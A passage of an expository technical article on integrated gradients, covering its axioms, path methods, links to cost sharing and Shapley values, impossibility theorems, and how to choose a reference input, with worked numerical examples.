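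Fewer steps may be enough if only the order of the features matters. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used integrated gradients to find words that an attacker had altered to fool a text classifier. The ranking quality levelled off after 25 steps, but the detector built on the scores continued to improve. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.803 with 10 steps to 0.839 with 100.

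These results don't support using the same number of steps for every network. A sensible procedure is to start with the library's default and double the number of steps until both the total and the individual scores stop changing. More steps only bring the sum closer to the integral, so they can't correct for a poor reference input.

### The first tests, in 2016

Sundararajan and colleagues first compared integrated gradients with plain gradients on GoogleNet, using an ablation test on 150 randomly chosen photographs. They ranked the pixels by each method and blacked out the top 5,000, about 10% of the image, in 50 steps of 100 pixels. The score of the predicted class fell further under the integrated gradients ranking.

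The researchers themselves doubted the test because the blacked-out images often looked unnatural. Using black also favoured integrated gradients, which had a black image as its reference. Blacking out a pixel that is already dark changes almost nothing, and the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ gives such a pixel a low score. The plain gradient has no such factor and may rank it highly. The test didn't include a comparison with gradient×input, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from this multiplication and how much from averaging gradients along the line.

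The second test used boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues picked 100 photographs at random from those where the boxes covered less than two-thirds of the image and blacking out the boxes significantly lowered the score. In 82 of the 100, integrated gradients put a larger share of its total attribution inside the boxes than the plain gradient did. The average difference between the shares was 8.4%.

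A result of 82 out of 100 would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good, so chance doesn't explain it. But a network may rely on an object's surroundings as well as on the object. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf it was on. If the network really used the leaf, a method that correctly highlighted it would score lower for doing so.

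They also looked through many heatmaps and mostly preferred those from integrated gradients, but admitted that this judgment was subjective and open to cherry-picking. They left DeepLIFT out of the comparison because they wanted methods that are easy to implement. The 2016 evidence is therefore only about whether integrated gradients improves on the plain gradient.

The language model from the same year shows more directly what averaging changes. The two methods compare as follows when the model predicts "than" after "the shareholders claimed more".

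| Word | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 | −0.1814 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 | −0.1363 |
| claimed | 0.0054 | 0.1890 |
| more | −0.0009 | 0.6609 |

The integrated gradients add up to 0.5322, close to the predicted probability of 0.5307, and "more" now has by far the highest score. In the other example, the earlier "ual" moves from fourth place to first, with about twice the score of "after".

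The scores also helped uncover a flaw in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several carbon atoms in one molecule received exactly the same score, 0.0043, even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's single convolution layer, which made it treat atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds identically, whatever their neighbours were. The architecture confirms this finding, so it doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. But the plain gradient would also have been identical for those atoms, so the case is evidence that attributions are useful for debugging, not that integrated gradients was needed.

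## What the axioms settle and what they leave open

The case for integrated gradients rests more on axioms than on the 2016 tests. Completeness and sensitivity, the two axioms that saturation motivates, determine very little on their own.

### Useless rules that satisfy the axioms

One possible rule gives the whole difference F(x) − F(x′) to the first feature whose value differs between the input and the reference, and zero to every other feature. The scores add up to the difference, so the rule is complete. If only one feature differs, that feature gets the difference, so the rule also has the sensitivity property. Yet when a photograph is compared with a black image, the rule assigns the whole difference to the first pixel that isn't black, usually in the top left corner.

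Completeness alone is weaker still. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) wrote that it implies sensitivity, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is true of integrated gradients and similar methods but not of attribution methods in general. For example, a rule that always attributes the whole change in output to x₁, even when only x₂ has changed, is complete but not sensitive.

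The dummy property excludes the first-pixel rule. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ at (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), the rule gives x₁ a score of 1 although the function does not depend on x₁. But a slightly amended rule, which gives the whole score to the first differing feature that the function depends on, satisfies the property.

Linearity excludes the amended rule. A method is linear if the scores for aF + bG are always a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. For example, if a prediction is the average of two networks' outputs, its scores must be the average of the two networks' scores. At (1, 1), the amended rule gives (1, 0) for the function x₁ and (0, 1) for the function x₂, so linearity requires (1, 1) for x₁ + x₂, but the rule gives (2, 0).

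A better rule changes the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in a fixed order, and credits each with the resulting change in output. This rule satisfies all the axioms so far, but it can give different scores to features that play the same part in the function. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), raising x₁ first changes nothing and raising x₂ then adds 1, so the scores are (0, 1). The symmetry axiom forbids this. If swapping two features never changes the output, they must get equal scores whenever their input values are equal and their reference values are equal.

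| Rule | Completeness and sensitivity | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the first feature that differs | yes | no | yes | no |
| All to the first differing feature that the function uses | yes | yes | no | no |
| One feature at a time, in a fixed order | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Other paths from the reference to the input

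The one-at-a-time rule and integrated gradients both add up gradients on the way from the reference to the input, but they take different routes. Let γ(α) be any continuous path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, made up of finitely many smooth pieces. The path method for γ gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · (dγᵢ/dα) dα

where the partial derivative is the one at γ(α). On the straight line, dγᵢ/dα is the constant xᵢ − xᵢ′, and the formula becomes integrated gradients.

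Every path method is complete, linear and implementation invariant and has the dummy property. The paths differ in how they divide the credit when features interact. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0):

| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| (α, α²) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Straight line (α, α) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

A path (α, αᵏ) gives x₁ a score of 1/(k + 1), which can be any value between 0 and 1 depending on k. If the function is a sum of one-feature terms, such as x₁² + 3x₂, the path doesn't affect the scores, because each feature's score is the change in its own term.

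### A theorem about sharing costs

Economists studied these methods long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In a cost-sharing problem, n users demand amounts x₁, …, xₙ of a service and must divide the total cost, F(x). Aumann and Shapley's 1974 method increases all demands from zero in fixed proportions and charges each user the marginal cost of each unit they add. This is mathematically the same as integrated gradients with a reference of zero.

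*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) gives a direct proof that a cost-sharing method is complete and linear and has the dummy property if and only if it is an average of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no demand decreases along a path. The average may include infinitely many paths. Friedman had already shown in 1997 that additive methods with the dummy property are averages of this kind.

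In cost sharing, requiring the dummy property is a policy choice. A postal service that charges one price for all domestic letters makes some senders pay for costs that others cause, and many people consider this fair. Dropping the property is harder to justify in feature attribution, because an attribution is meant to describe what the function depends on.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues built an argument on Friedman's theorem. They claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. If both claims were true, anyone who accepted the axioms and wanted a single-path method would have to use integrated gradients.

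### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the first step. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost function is smooth, is zero when demand is zero, and never falls when demand rises, and that nobody's share is negative. These assumptions need not hold for a network. Its ReLUs can make it non-smooth, its reference need not be zero, its output can fall as a feature rises, and its attributions must sometimes be negative to sum to the change in output.

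Without these assumptions the claim is false, because paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For example, for x₁x₂ at (0.5, 1) with reference (0, 0), a path could raise x₁ to 1, then raise x₂ to 1, then lower x₁ to 0.5. Raising x₁ adds nothing while x₂ is 0, raising x₂ adds 1, and lowering x₁ takes away 0.5, so the scores are −0.5 and 1. They add up to the output, 0.5, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output for non-negative inputs. No average of monotone paths could produce a negative score here. Cost sharing rules out this method from the start because it would pay a user for demanding more.

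Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls when any feature moves from its reference value towards its actual value. With this axiom, the theorem holds for smooth functions whether or not they are monotone. The proof converts a general function into a cost function:

1. Change the coordinates so that the reference is zero and every feature increases towards the input.
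2. Add c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ to the function. A smooth function on a bounded range has bounded slopes, so large enough coefficients ensure that the sum never decreases.
3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the sum.
4. Subtract the scores of the added terms, which linearity permits.

The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the corners. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method can satisfy the original axioms without being an average of paths, monotone or not. They also found the same mistake in how two later uniqueness proofs, published in 2020, borrowed from cost sharing.

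Lerma and Lucas identified a flaw in the second step as well in 2021. Symmetry only restricts features with equal values, so a path may bend when the values differ. In the serial cost method, for example, which Friedman also studied, all features rise from zero at the same speed and each stops when it reaches its value. Features with equal values move together, so symmetry holds. For x₁x₂ at (1, 3), the path goes diagonally to (1, 1), which adds 0.5 to each feature's score. Then x₂ rises alone to 3, which adds another 2 to its score. The final scores are 0.5 and 2.5, compared with 1.5 each on the straight line.

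### Four characterisations of integrated gradients

In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the uniqueness claim in four ways. For each combination of assumptions in the table, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all of them.

| Distinctive assumption | Other assumptions |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and scale invariance | A single monotone path |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
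| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy property |
| A fixed division of products of powers | Continuity under Taylor approximation |

Scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. The serial path is not scale invariant. If we measure x₂ in units three times as large, the input (1, 3) becomes (1, 1), the function becomes 3x₁x₂, and the scores change from (0.5, 2.5) to (1.5, 1.5). With scale invariance, we can rescale any comparison in which all features change so that it runs from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). All the features then have equal values, and symmetry requires them to move together along the diagonal.

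Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. For example, if an investment's return depends only on the total invested, each investor's share of the return must match their share of the money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining networks.

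Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change, meaning the score divided by xᵢ − xᵢ′. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between the reference and the input, its score per unit must not be greater either. The axiom applies even when the two slopes belong to different functions, and it requires a score of zero for any feature that hasn't changed. For ReLU networks, this characterisation needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that doesn't rely on derivatives.

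The last characterisation starts from products such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. At (2, 2), with a reference of zero, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of this to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to their powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this division equitable because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. But setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so someone interested in which features are necessary could just as reasonably prefer an equal split. The continuity condition then extends the division from products to all functions with a convergent Taylor series. For a ReLU network, the scores are the limit of those obtained by replacing the ReLUs with increasingly sharp softplus units, provided that the line from the reference to the input doesn't run along a corner of the function.

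The characterisations make the uniqueness claim rigorous, but they don't prove that integrated gradients is the best method. A user has to accept at least one set of axioms, and the distinctive axioms are less obvious than completeness or the dummy property. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and treat the distinctive axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is preferable.

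None of the four sets of axioms guarantees stable scores. For max(x₁, x₂) and a reference of zero, integrated gradients has the same jump near a tie as gradient×input. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that such jumps can't happen if the network's gradient changes at a bounded rate, which it doesn't do at corners.

### Shapley values and the smaller of two features

The Shapley value is the best-known alternative that satisfies the main axioms. It applies the one-at-a-time rule to every possible order of the n features and averages the results, so it is an average of n! monotone path methods. It satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and symmetry, so these axioms give no reason to prefer integrated gradients.

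The two methods disagree about min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), where the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line the points are (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller feature and the partial derivatives are 1 and 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1, 0). For the Shapley value there are two orders:

| Order | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
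| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients assumes that the features grow together in fixed proportions, so x₁ is the bottleneck throughout. The Shapley value assumes that each feature is either at its reference value or fully present. Neither feature produces any output alone, so they share the credit, as they did under DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule.

The better assumption depends on the features. If they are the quantities of two ingredients and the output is the number of cakes one can bake, increasing them in fixed proportions makes sense because each intermediate point is a smaller batch. If they are yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as a diagnosis and a family history, intermediate values have no meaning, and the Shapley value's combinations are easier to interpret. For photographs, neither assumption is obviously right, because a half-bright image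 and an image with some pixels blacked out can both be unlike the training data.

Proportionality also separates the two methods. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64. Integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, a 1 to 3 ratio, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and an image has far more than ten features, so software has to sample the orders or use shortcuts. Integrated gradients follows only one path, however many features there are.

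The name "Shapley value" also refers to more than one method. A version common in machine learning replaces a missing feature with values from a reference distribution, while another averages the output over the data points that match the features present. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two agree only if the features are statistically independent. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), the replacement version gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The matching version gives 0.25 to each, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The matching version therefore violates the dummy property as defined here, since it gives a nonzero score to x₂, which the function ignores.

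### Two patches, either of which is enough

Most of these comparisons use formulas of one or two features. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, tried to reproduce the redundant pair in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They started with an image of random noise and optimised two patches of pixels so that each raised the score of a chosen class. They also penalised any change in that score when one patch was removed and the other remained. Either patch was then enough for the prediction, so a good method should give them equal credit.

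They graded the methods by the correlation, across images, between the two patches' total scores. In a control where one patch had no effect on the class score, they measured the share of the attribution that went to that patch.

| Method | Correlation between redundant patches | Share given to a patch with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
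| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it tends to select one patch and leave out the other. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, has the highest correlation. Khakzar and colleagues warn against taking this as a success, since the method also assigns importance to patches that have no effect.

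Another weakness of the correlation as a measure of equal credit is that it can be low even when the credit is split almost equally. If a complete method divides a constant total between two patches, one score can rise only if the other falls. Splits of 0.49 and 0.51 in one image and 0.51 and 0.49 in the next are almost equal, but the correlation between the two patches' scores is −1. The low figure for integrated gradients therefore doesn't show that it divided the credit unfairly, and the plain gradient's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it handles saturation better.

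The control is also consistent with the theorem that integrated gradients has the dummy property. Khakzar and colleagues made sure that inserting or removing the whole patch left the class score unchanged, but the dummy property only covers features that the function ignores at every input, and the network may well respond to a half-faded patch or to some of its pixels. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as an early attempt to test axioms on a trained network instead of through theory alone.

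### An impossibility theorem

Attribution scores can be correct and still be useless for some questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved this for a large family of methods. They considered the use of attributions to infer how a model behaves near the input, for instance whether a slightly higher income would help a rejected loan applicant.

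The clipped unit and two other small networks illustrate the problem. The input is x = 2 and the reference is 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at 1 for all three functions. But a small increase in x leaves the first function's output unchanged, raises the second's and lowers the third's.

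Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a small increase in x will raise the output. The score is 1 for each function, so any rule based on it gives the answer "yes" with the same probability q for each. That answer is right with probability q for the second function and 1 − q for the third, which is no better than guessing "yes" with probability q without looking at the model.

A rule's sensitivity is its rate of correct yes answers (unrelated to the sensitivity axiom), and its specificity is its rate of correct no answers. Bilodeau and colleagues take both rates in the worst case over the models in question and prove that they can't add up to more than 1. Flipping a coin achieves exactly 1, so in this sense the rule can do no better than random guessing.

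Linearity extends the argument to many features. The version of the axiom used here concerns functions without interactions, which are sums of one-feature terms. Together with completeness, it makes each feature's score equal to the change in that feature's own term between the reference and the input. The other features' scores therefore give no information about the shape of that term. This is why the argument applies to both integrated gradients and the common Shapley-based methods. Choosing another path wouldn't help, since every path gives the same scores for such functions.

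The theorem also requires the class of models to include functions that can change direction between the reference and the neighbourhood of the input, as the three above do. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the score divided by the change in the feature gives the correct slope.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Its values for the three functions are 0, 1 and −1, which correctly describe the effect of a very small change. In this respect, the theorem is a sharper form of the conflict between local and global attribution that Srinivas and Fleuret derived earlier by counting coefficients.

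Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then, where possible, answer it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the example, one run at x = 2.1 is enough to tell the three functions apart. This advice is sound for questions about a few features, but following it takes a lot of computation when a question involves many features at once, as the redundant pair showed on a small scale.

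The result is a worst case, so it doesn't imply that integrated gradients performs at chance on a typical trained network. It also doesn't show that complete methods fail at what they are designed to do, which is to divide the change in output between the reference and the input among the features. In all three functions, the output is 1 higher at 2 than at 0, and x is responsible for the whole difference.

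### Later readings and a theorem about rankings

Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's axioms, but an inference from its scores fails. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey summarises the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The survey more convincingly attributes disagreement to the methods' different choices about the reference, the path and the meaning of a missing feature. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

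*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated in the data. "Complete" in this theorem means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose i₁ and i₂ nearly always have the same value. Training may then produce a model that relies mostly on i₁ or an equally accurate one that relies mostly on i₂. A complete ranking that is faithful to each model has to put i₁ first for one and i₂ first for the other, so it can't be stable, which would require the same ranking for both.

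The size of the problem depends on the type of model. The lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep only one of two similar features, can give one a score and the other none. Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable but leaves such features close to a tie. A user who only wants to explain one fixed network can give up stability across models instead, so the theorem doesn't count against using integrated gradients for that purpose.

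### The axioms hold for every reference input

All the axioms about comparisons take the reference input as given. Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′) for whatever x′ the user chooses. Symmetry applies only if the reference values are equal, and scale invariance converts the reference along with the input. Integrated gradients therefore satisfies them with any reference.

For the clipped unit at x = 2, four references give four different scores:

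| Reference input | Output at the reference | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

With a reference of 1.5, the score is zero, as it was for the gradient. This violates no axiom, because the output is the same at 1.5 and at 2, so there is no difference to explain. A user who picked that reference would learn nothing about the rise from 0 to 1, despite using a method meant to overcome saturation.

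A user who averages the scores over many references still has to choose the distribution of references. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness and sensitivity have counterparts for this case, with F(x′) replaced by the average output over the references, but these counterparts hold for every distribution. The two axioms justify having a reference input, but they don't determine which one to use.

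## Choosing the reference input

The axioms hold for any reference input, so users have to choose one on other grounds. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a reference that contains no signal and produces a network output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition.

### An output near zero and an absence of signal

Attributions are easier to interpret when the network's output for the reference is near zero. If the network gives a class a score of 0.9 for the input and 0 for the reference, the attributions add up to the full 0.9. If the reference scores 0.3, they add up to only 0.6.

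The output condition is not enough, because an input full of signal can also score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point to adversarial examples, where a tiny alteration can make a photograph score zero for the class in question. If that altered photograph were the reference, the attributions would partly reflect its contents instead of the input's.

A two-feature function shows the same effect. Take F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the input (5, 1), where the output is 4.

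| Reference input | Output at the reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both references satisfy the output condition, and the integrated gradients scores add up to 4 in both cases. But in the second row, x₂ gets all the credit only because its reference value is high. The requirement that the reference contain no signal is meant to exclude (5, 5).

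### The challenge from object detection

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* rejects the output condition. Its main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and gives each one a class score and the coordinates of a box around it. Given a completely black image, DETR still produces boxes with nonzero coordinates. The paper suggests that the output condition seemed reasonable in 2017 because the softmax function makes near-zero scores easy to obtain. It proposes choosing the reference by its content alone, then explaining the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the reference, even if the reference output isn't zero.

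The objection is right about coordinates, because their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the model places the left edge of a box at pixel 100 for the black image and at pixel 250 for the photograph. If the software measured positions from pixel 100 instead, the outputs would be 0 and 150. The reference would then satisfy the output condition, although the difference between the outputs would still be 150. Logits have the same problem, since adding a constant to all of them does not change the softmax scores.

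For class probabilities, zero does have a meaning, and the condition is a useful check. If the network gives a reference a 30% chance of being a tumour, the reference probably contains something that looks like one. But the scores from a completely undecided network depend on the number of classes. Each class gets 0.001 if there are 1,000 classes, and 0.5 if there are two. The condition is therefore better understood as a convenience for classifiers with many classes than as the mistake the paper calls it.

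Two of the paper's other arguments are weaker. One is that it is almost impossible to find an input that produces a given output. Researchers routinely search for such inputs by optimisation, as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013. The difficulty is that the search may end at something like an adversarial example. The other argument is that attributions should be graded by the mismatch between the sum of the scores and the change in output. In the paper's test on 1,194 photographs, this mismatch was 0.27 for DETR's class probabilities when integrated gradients started from features in an early part of the network, and 0.03 when it started from features closer to the output. The mismatch measures how accurate the numerical integration was. It can't help anyone choose a reference, because it shrinks to zero for every reference as the number of steps grows. All the experiments used an all-zero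 image as the reference, so they don't show how it compares with any alternative.

### The blind spot

Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value equals its reference value, because the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. DeepLIFT multiplies by the same difference, so it also gives the feature zero. Shapley values with a single reference do the same, since replacing a value with itself does not change the model's output.

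*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with blood sugar. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a level of 0, which would be fatal. If the reference is all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of zero. For example, let the risk be max(0, 4 − x), where x is the blood sugar level. At x = 0 the risk is 4. Blood sugar gets the full 4 with a reference of 5, a normal level in this example, but gets 0 with a reference of 0, even though the model and the patient are the same.

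If the reference is a single colour, pixels of that colour in a photograph get a score of zero. The same article shows a heatmap for a killer whale, made with a black reference, in which the black parts of the animal are not highlighted, even though they make up much of what a person would recognise. A white reference would hide the white parts instead. Pixels close to the reference colour also tend to get lower scores. With a black reference, and with black as 0 and white as 1, a pixel of 0.9 gets nine times the score of a pixel of 0.1 if their average gradients are equal.

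Sundararajan and colleagues knew that integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature whose value matches the reference. This follows from the purpose of a reference, which is to represent the absence of features, since an absent feature should get no credit. Problems arise when the same value can also represent something real, such as a black fin. Integrated gradients takes the idea of absence from game theory, where a player either joins a coalition or stays out of it. A network's inputs can't be left out in this way, because the network processes every value it receives as data.

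### One loan application, three comparisons

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with the formula

score = income − 2 × debt + 5 × years in current job

where income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and approves applications that score at least 30. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and one year in the job scores 40 − 30 + 5 = 15, so the bank refuses the loan.

The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and four years in the job, and scores 50. Another applicant, with an income of 35, a debt of 5 and one year in the job, scores exactly 30 and gets the loan.

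| Reference input | Change in score | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | +15 | +40 | −30 | +5 |
| Average applicant | −35 | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Applicant who was just approved | −15 | +5 | −20 | 0 |

The model is linear, so gradient-based methods and Shapley values agree on every row when they use the same reference. An applicant who asks "Why is my score so far below average?" should hear that the short time in the job is the largest reason. One who asks "Why did that person get a loan when I didn't?" should hear that debt is the whole reason and that the higher income helped. The row for zeros compares the applicant with somebody who has no income, no debt and no time in the job, a comparison few people would ask for.

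The other two rows are equally accurate. Sarpong and Commey describe the reference as the answer to "Compared to what?", and in the loan example only the applicant can give that answer.

### Zero and the average

Zero is the most common choice. Using it assumes that a value of zero carries no information, which is plausible for the dark background of a handwritten digit but not for blood sugar. The assumption makes even less sense for categories. In an example from *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021), a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 as labels for four categories, so zero is just one of them.

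Users who choose the average of the data as the reference input assume that a typical case is neutral. Many make this choice without noticing, by using zeros after standardising their data, which subtracts each feature's average. The average is closer to whichever class is more common in the data, and it may describe a case that can't exist. For example, if half the applicants own their homes and the feature is 1 for owners and 0 for everyone else, its average is 0.5, a value that no applicant has.

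Physical systems make the problem of impossible cases sharper, because the laws of physics determine which states can occur. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, examined it with Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection that meteorologists use to study chaos. Its state consists of three numbers, which change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

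dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time, the state settles into loops around two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state a short time ahead almost perfectly.

A system that starts at (0, 0, 0) stays there, because all three rates of change are zero. But this state is unstable, and a system moving around the two lobes never visits it. An attribution that uses zero as the reference therefore explains how the forecast differs from the forecast for a state that doesn't occur. The average state isn't clearly a better reference. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so both average zero over a long run, and the average state lies between the lobes. Higgs and colleagues warn that an average state may never occur, especially in systems with many variables, and that a network trained on realistic states may behave oddly on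 such an input.

For weather forecasts, they suggest comparing the input with the usual conditions for that day of the year, another forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions). A real forecast has the advantage of being physically possible and makes the comparison easier to state, for example "Why does this forecast predict a storm when that one doesn't?"

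### Blur, noise and the most distant image

Researchers have designed several references specifically for photographs, partly to avoid the blind spot.

The reference can be a blurred copy of the photograph, an idea that goes back to work by Fong and Vedaldi in 2017. Using one means assuming that removing detail removes information, which matches how people think of an unclear picture. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the interior of a smooth surface gets little credit and edges get a lot. The user also has to decide how strongly to blur. A light blur may leave the object recognisable, and the model's output may then hardly differ between the reference and the input.

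The most distant image sets each pixel to whichever permitted value is farthest from its actual one. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of 200 becomes 0 and a pixel of 50 becomes 255. No pixel equals its reference value, so the blind spot disappears. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph that still shows the object's outlines. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out, this reference contains a lot of information about the original, so it can't represent a lack of information.

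Uniform noise draws every pixel at random from the permitted range, so it contains no information about the photograph. However, some pixels will be close to their actual values by chance and get scores near zero regardless of their importance. Averaging the scores over many noise images removes this effect. Uniform noise still assumes that pixels are independent, which is false for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

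Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has a more serious flaw. The references are then noisy copies of the input itself. If the noise is weak, the copies may lie on the same flat stretch as the input, like the reference of 1.5 for the clipped unit, and the saturation problem comes back. In a linear model, the scores average out to zero even if the noise is strong, because the noisy copies average out to the input. (Cutting the noise off at the limits of the permitted range changes this slightly.)

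### Samples from the training data

Instead of inventing a reference, one can use real examples. Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over references drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

score of feature i = the average of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)

where x′ is a random draw from D and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Because both are random, the software doesn't need to integrate along a whole line for each reference. It draws a new x′ and a new α each time, computes one gradient, and averages the results over, say, 500 draws. The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over D. With the same number of gradient computations, the sum approaches this target more slowly than with a single reference, because the average has to cover both the references and the positions on the lines.

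Averaging scores over several references from the data assumes that not knowing a feature means expecting it to vary as it does in the data. In nonlinear models, this can give a nonzero score to a feature at its average value, which would score 0 if the average were the reference. Suppose a patient's risk is (x − 5)², so that both low and high blood sugar are dangerous, and the patient's level is a healthy 5. If the reference is the average level, also 5, the score is 0. If the references are 3 and 7, the risk is 4 at each reference and 0 at the patient's level, so the average score is −4. The negative score is correct, because the patient's blood sugar lowers the risk compared with other people's. In a linear model, averaging over references gives the same scores as using the average reference. For example, averaging over a black and a white image is the same as using a mid-grey one, so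 mid-grey pixels still score 0.

An experiment on altered MNIST digits gives some evidence that expected gradients can reveal what a network uses. The brightness of each image's top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. An edge detector produced a more convincing picture of the digit, even though it did not use the network. With a black reference, integrated gradients would have given the corner of every 0 a score of zero, because that corner is also black.

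When the references come from the training data, the mix of examples in that data affects the attributions. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for tumour slides and 0 for healthy ones, and 90% of the training slides contain tumours. The average output is 0.9, so the attributions for a tumour slide add up to only 0.1. Most of the references are other tumour slides, and comparing one tumour with another reveals little about what makes it a tumour. Adding healthy slides to the data would change the attributions even if the network stayed the same.

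### Undecided points and examples of another class

Izzo and colleagues argued in 2020 that the reference should lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output switches from one class to the other. The attribution scores then explain why the input falls on one side of the boundary. This suits a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, and it makes the score of 30 in the loan example a natural reference.

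The weakness is that a boundary contains many points. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when x₁ + x₂ is above 10, and the input is (8, 6), whose sum exceeds the threshold by 4.

| Point on the boundary | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 3 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | −2 | 6 |
| (0, 10) | 8 | −4 |

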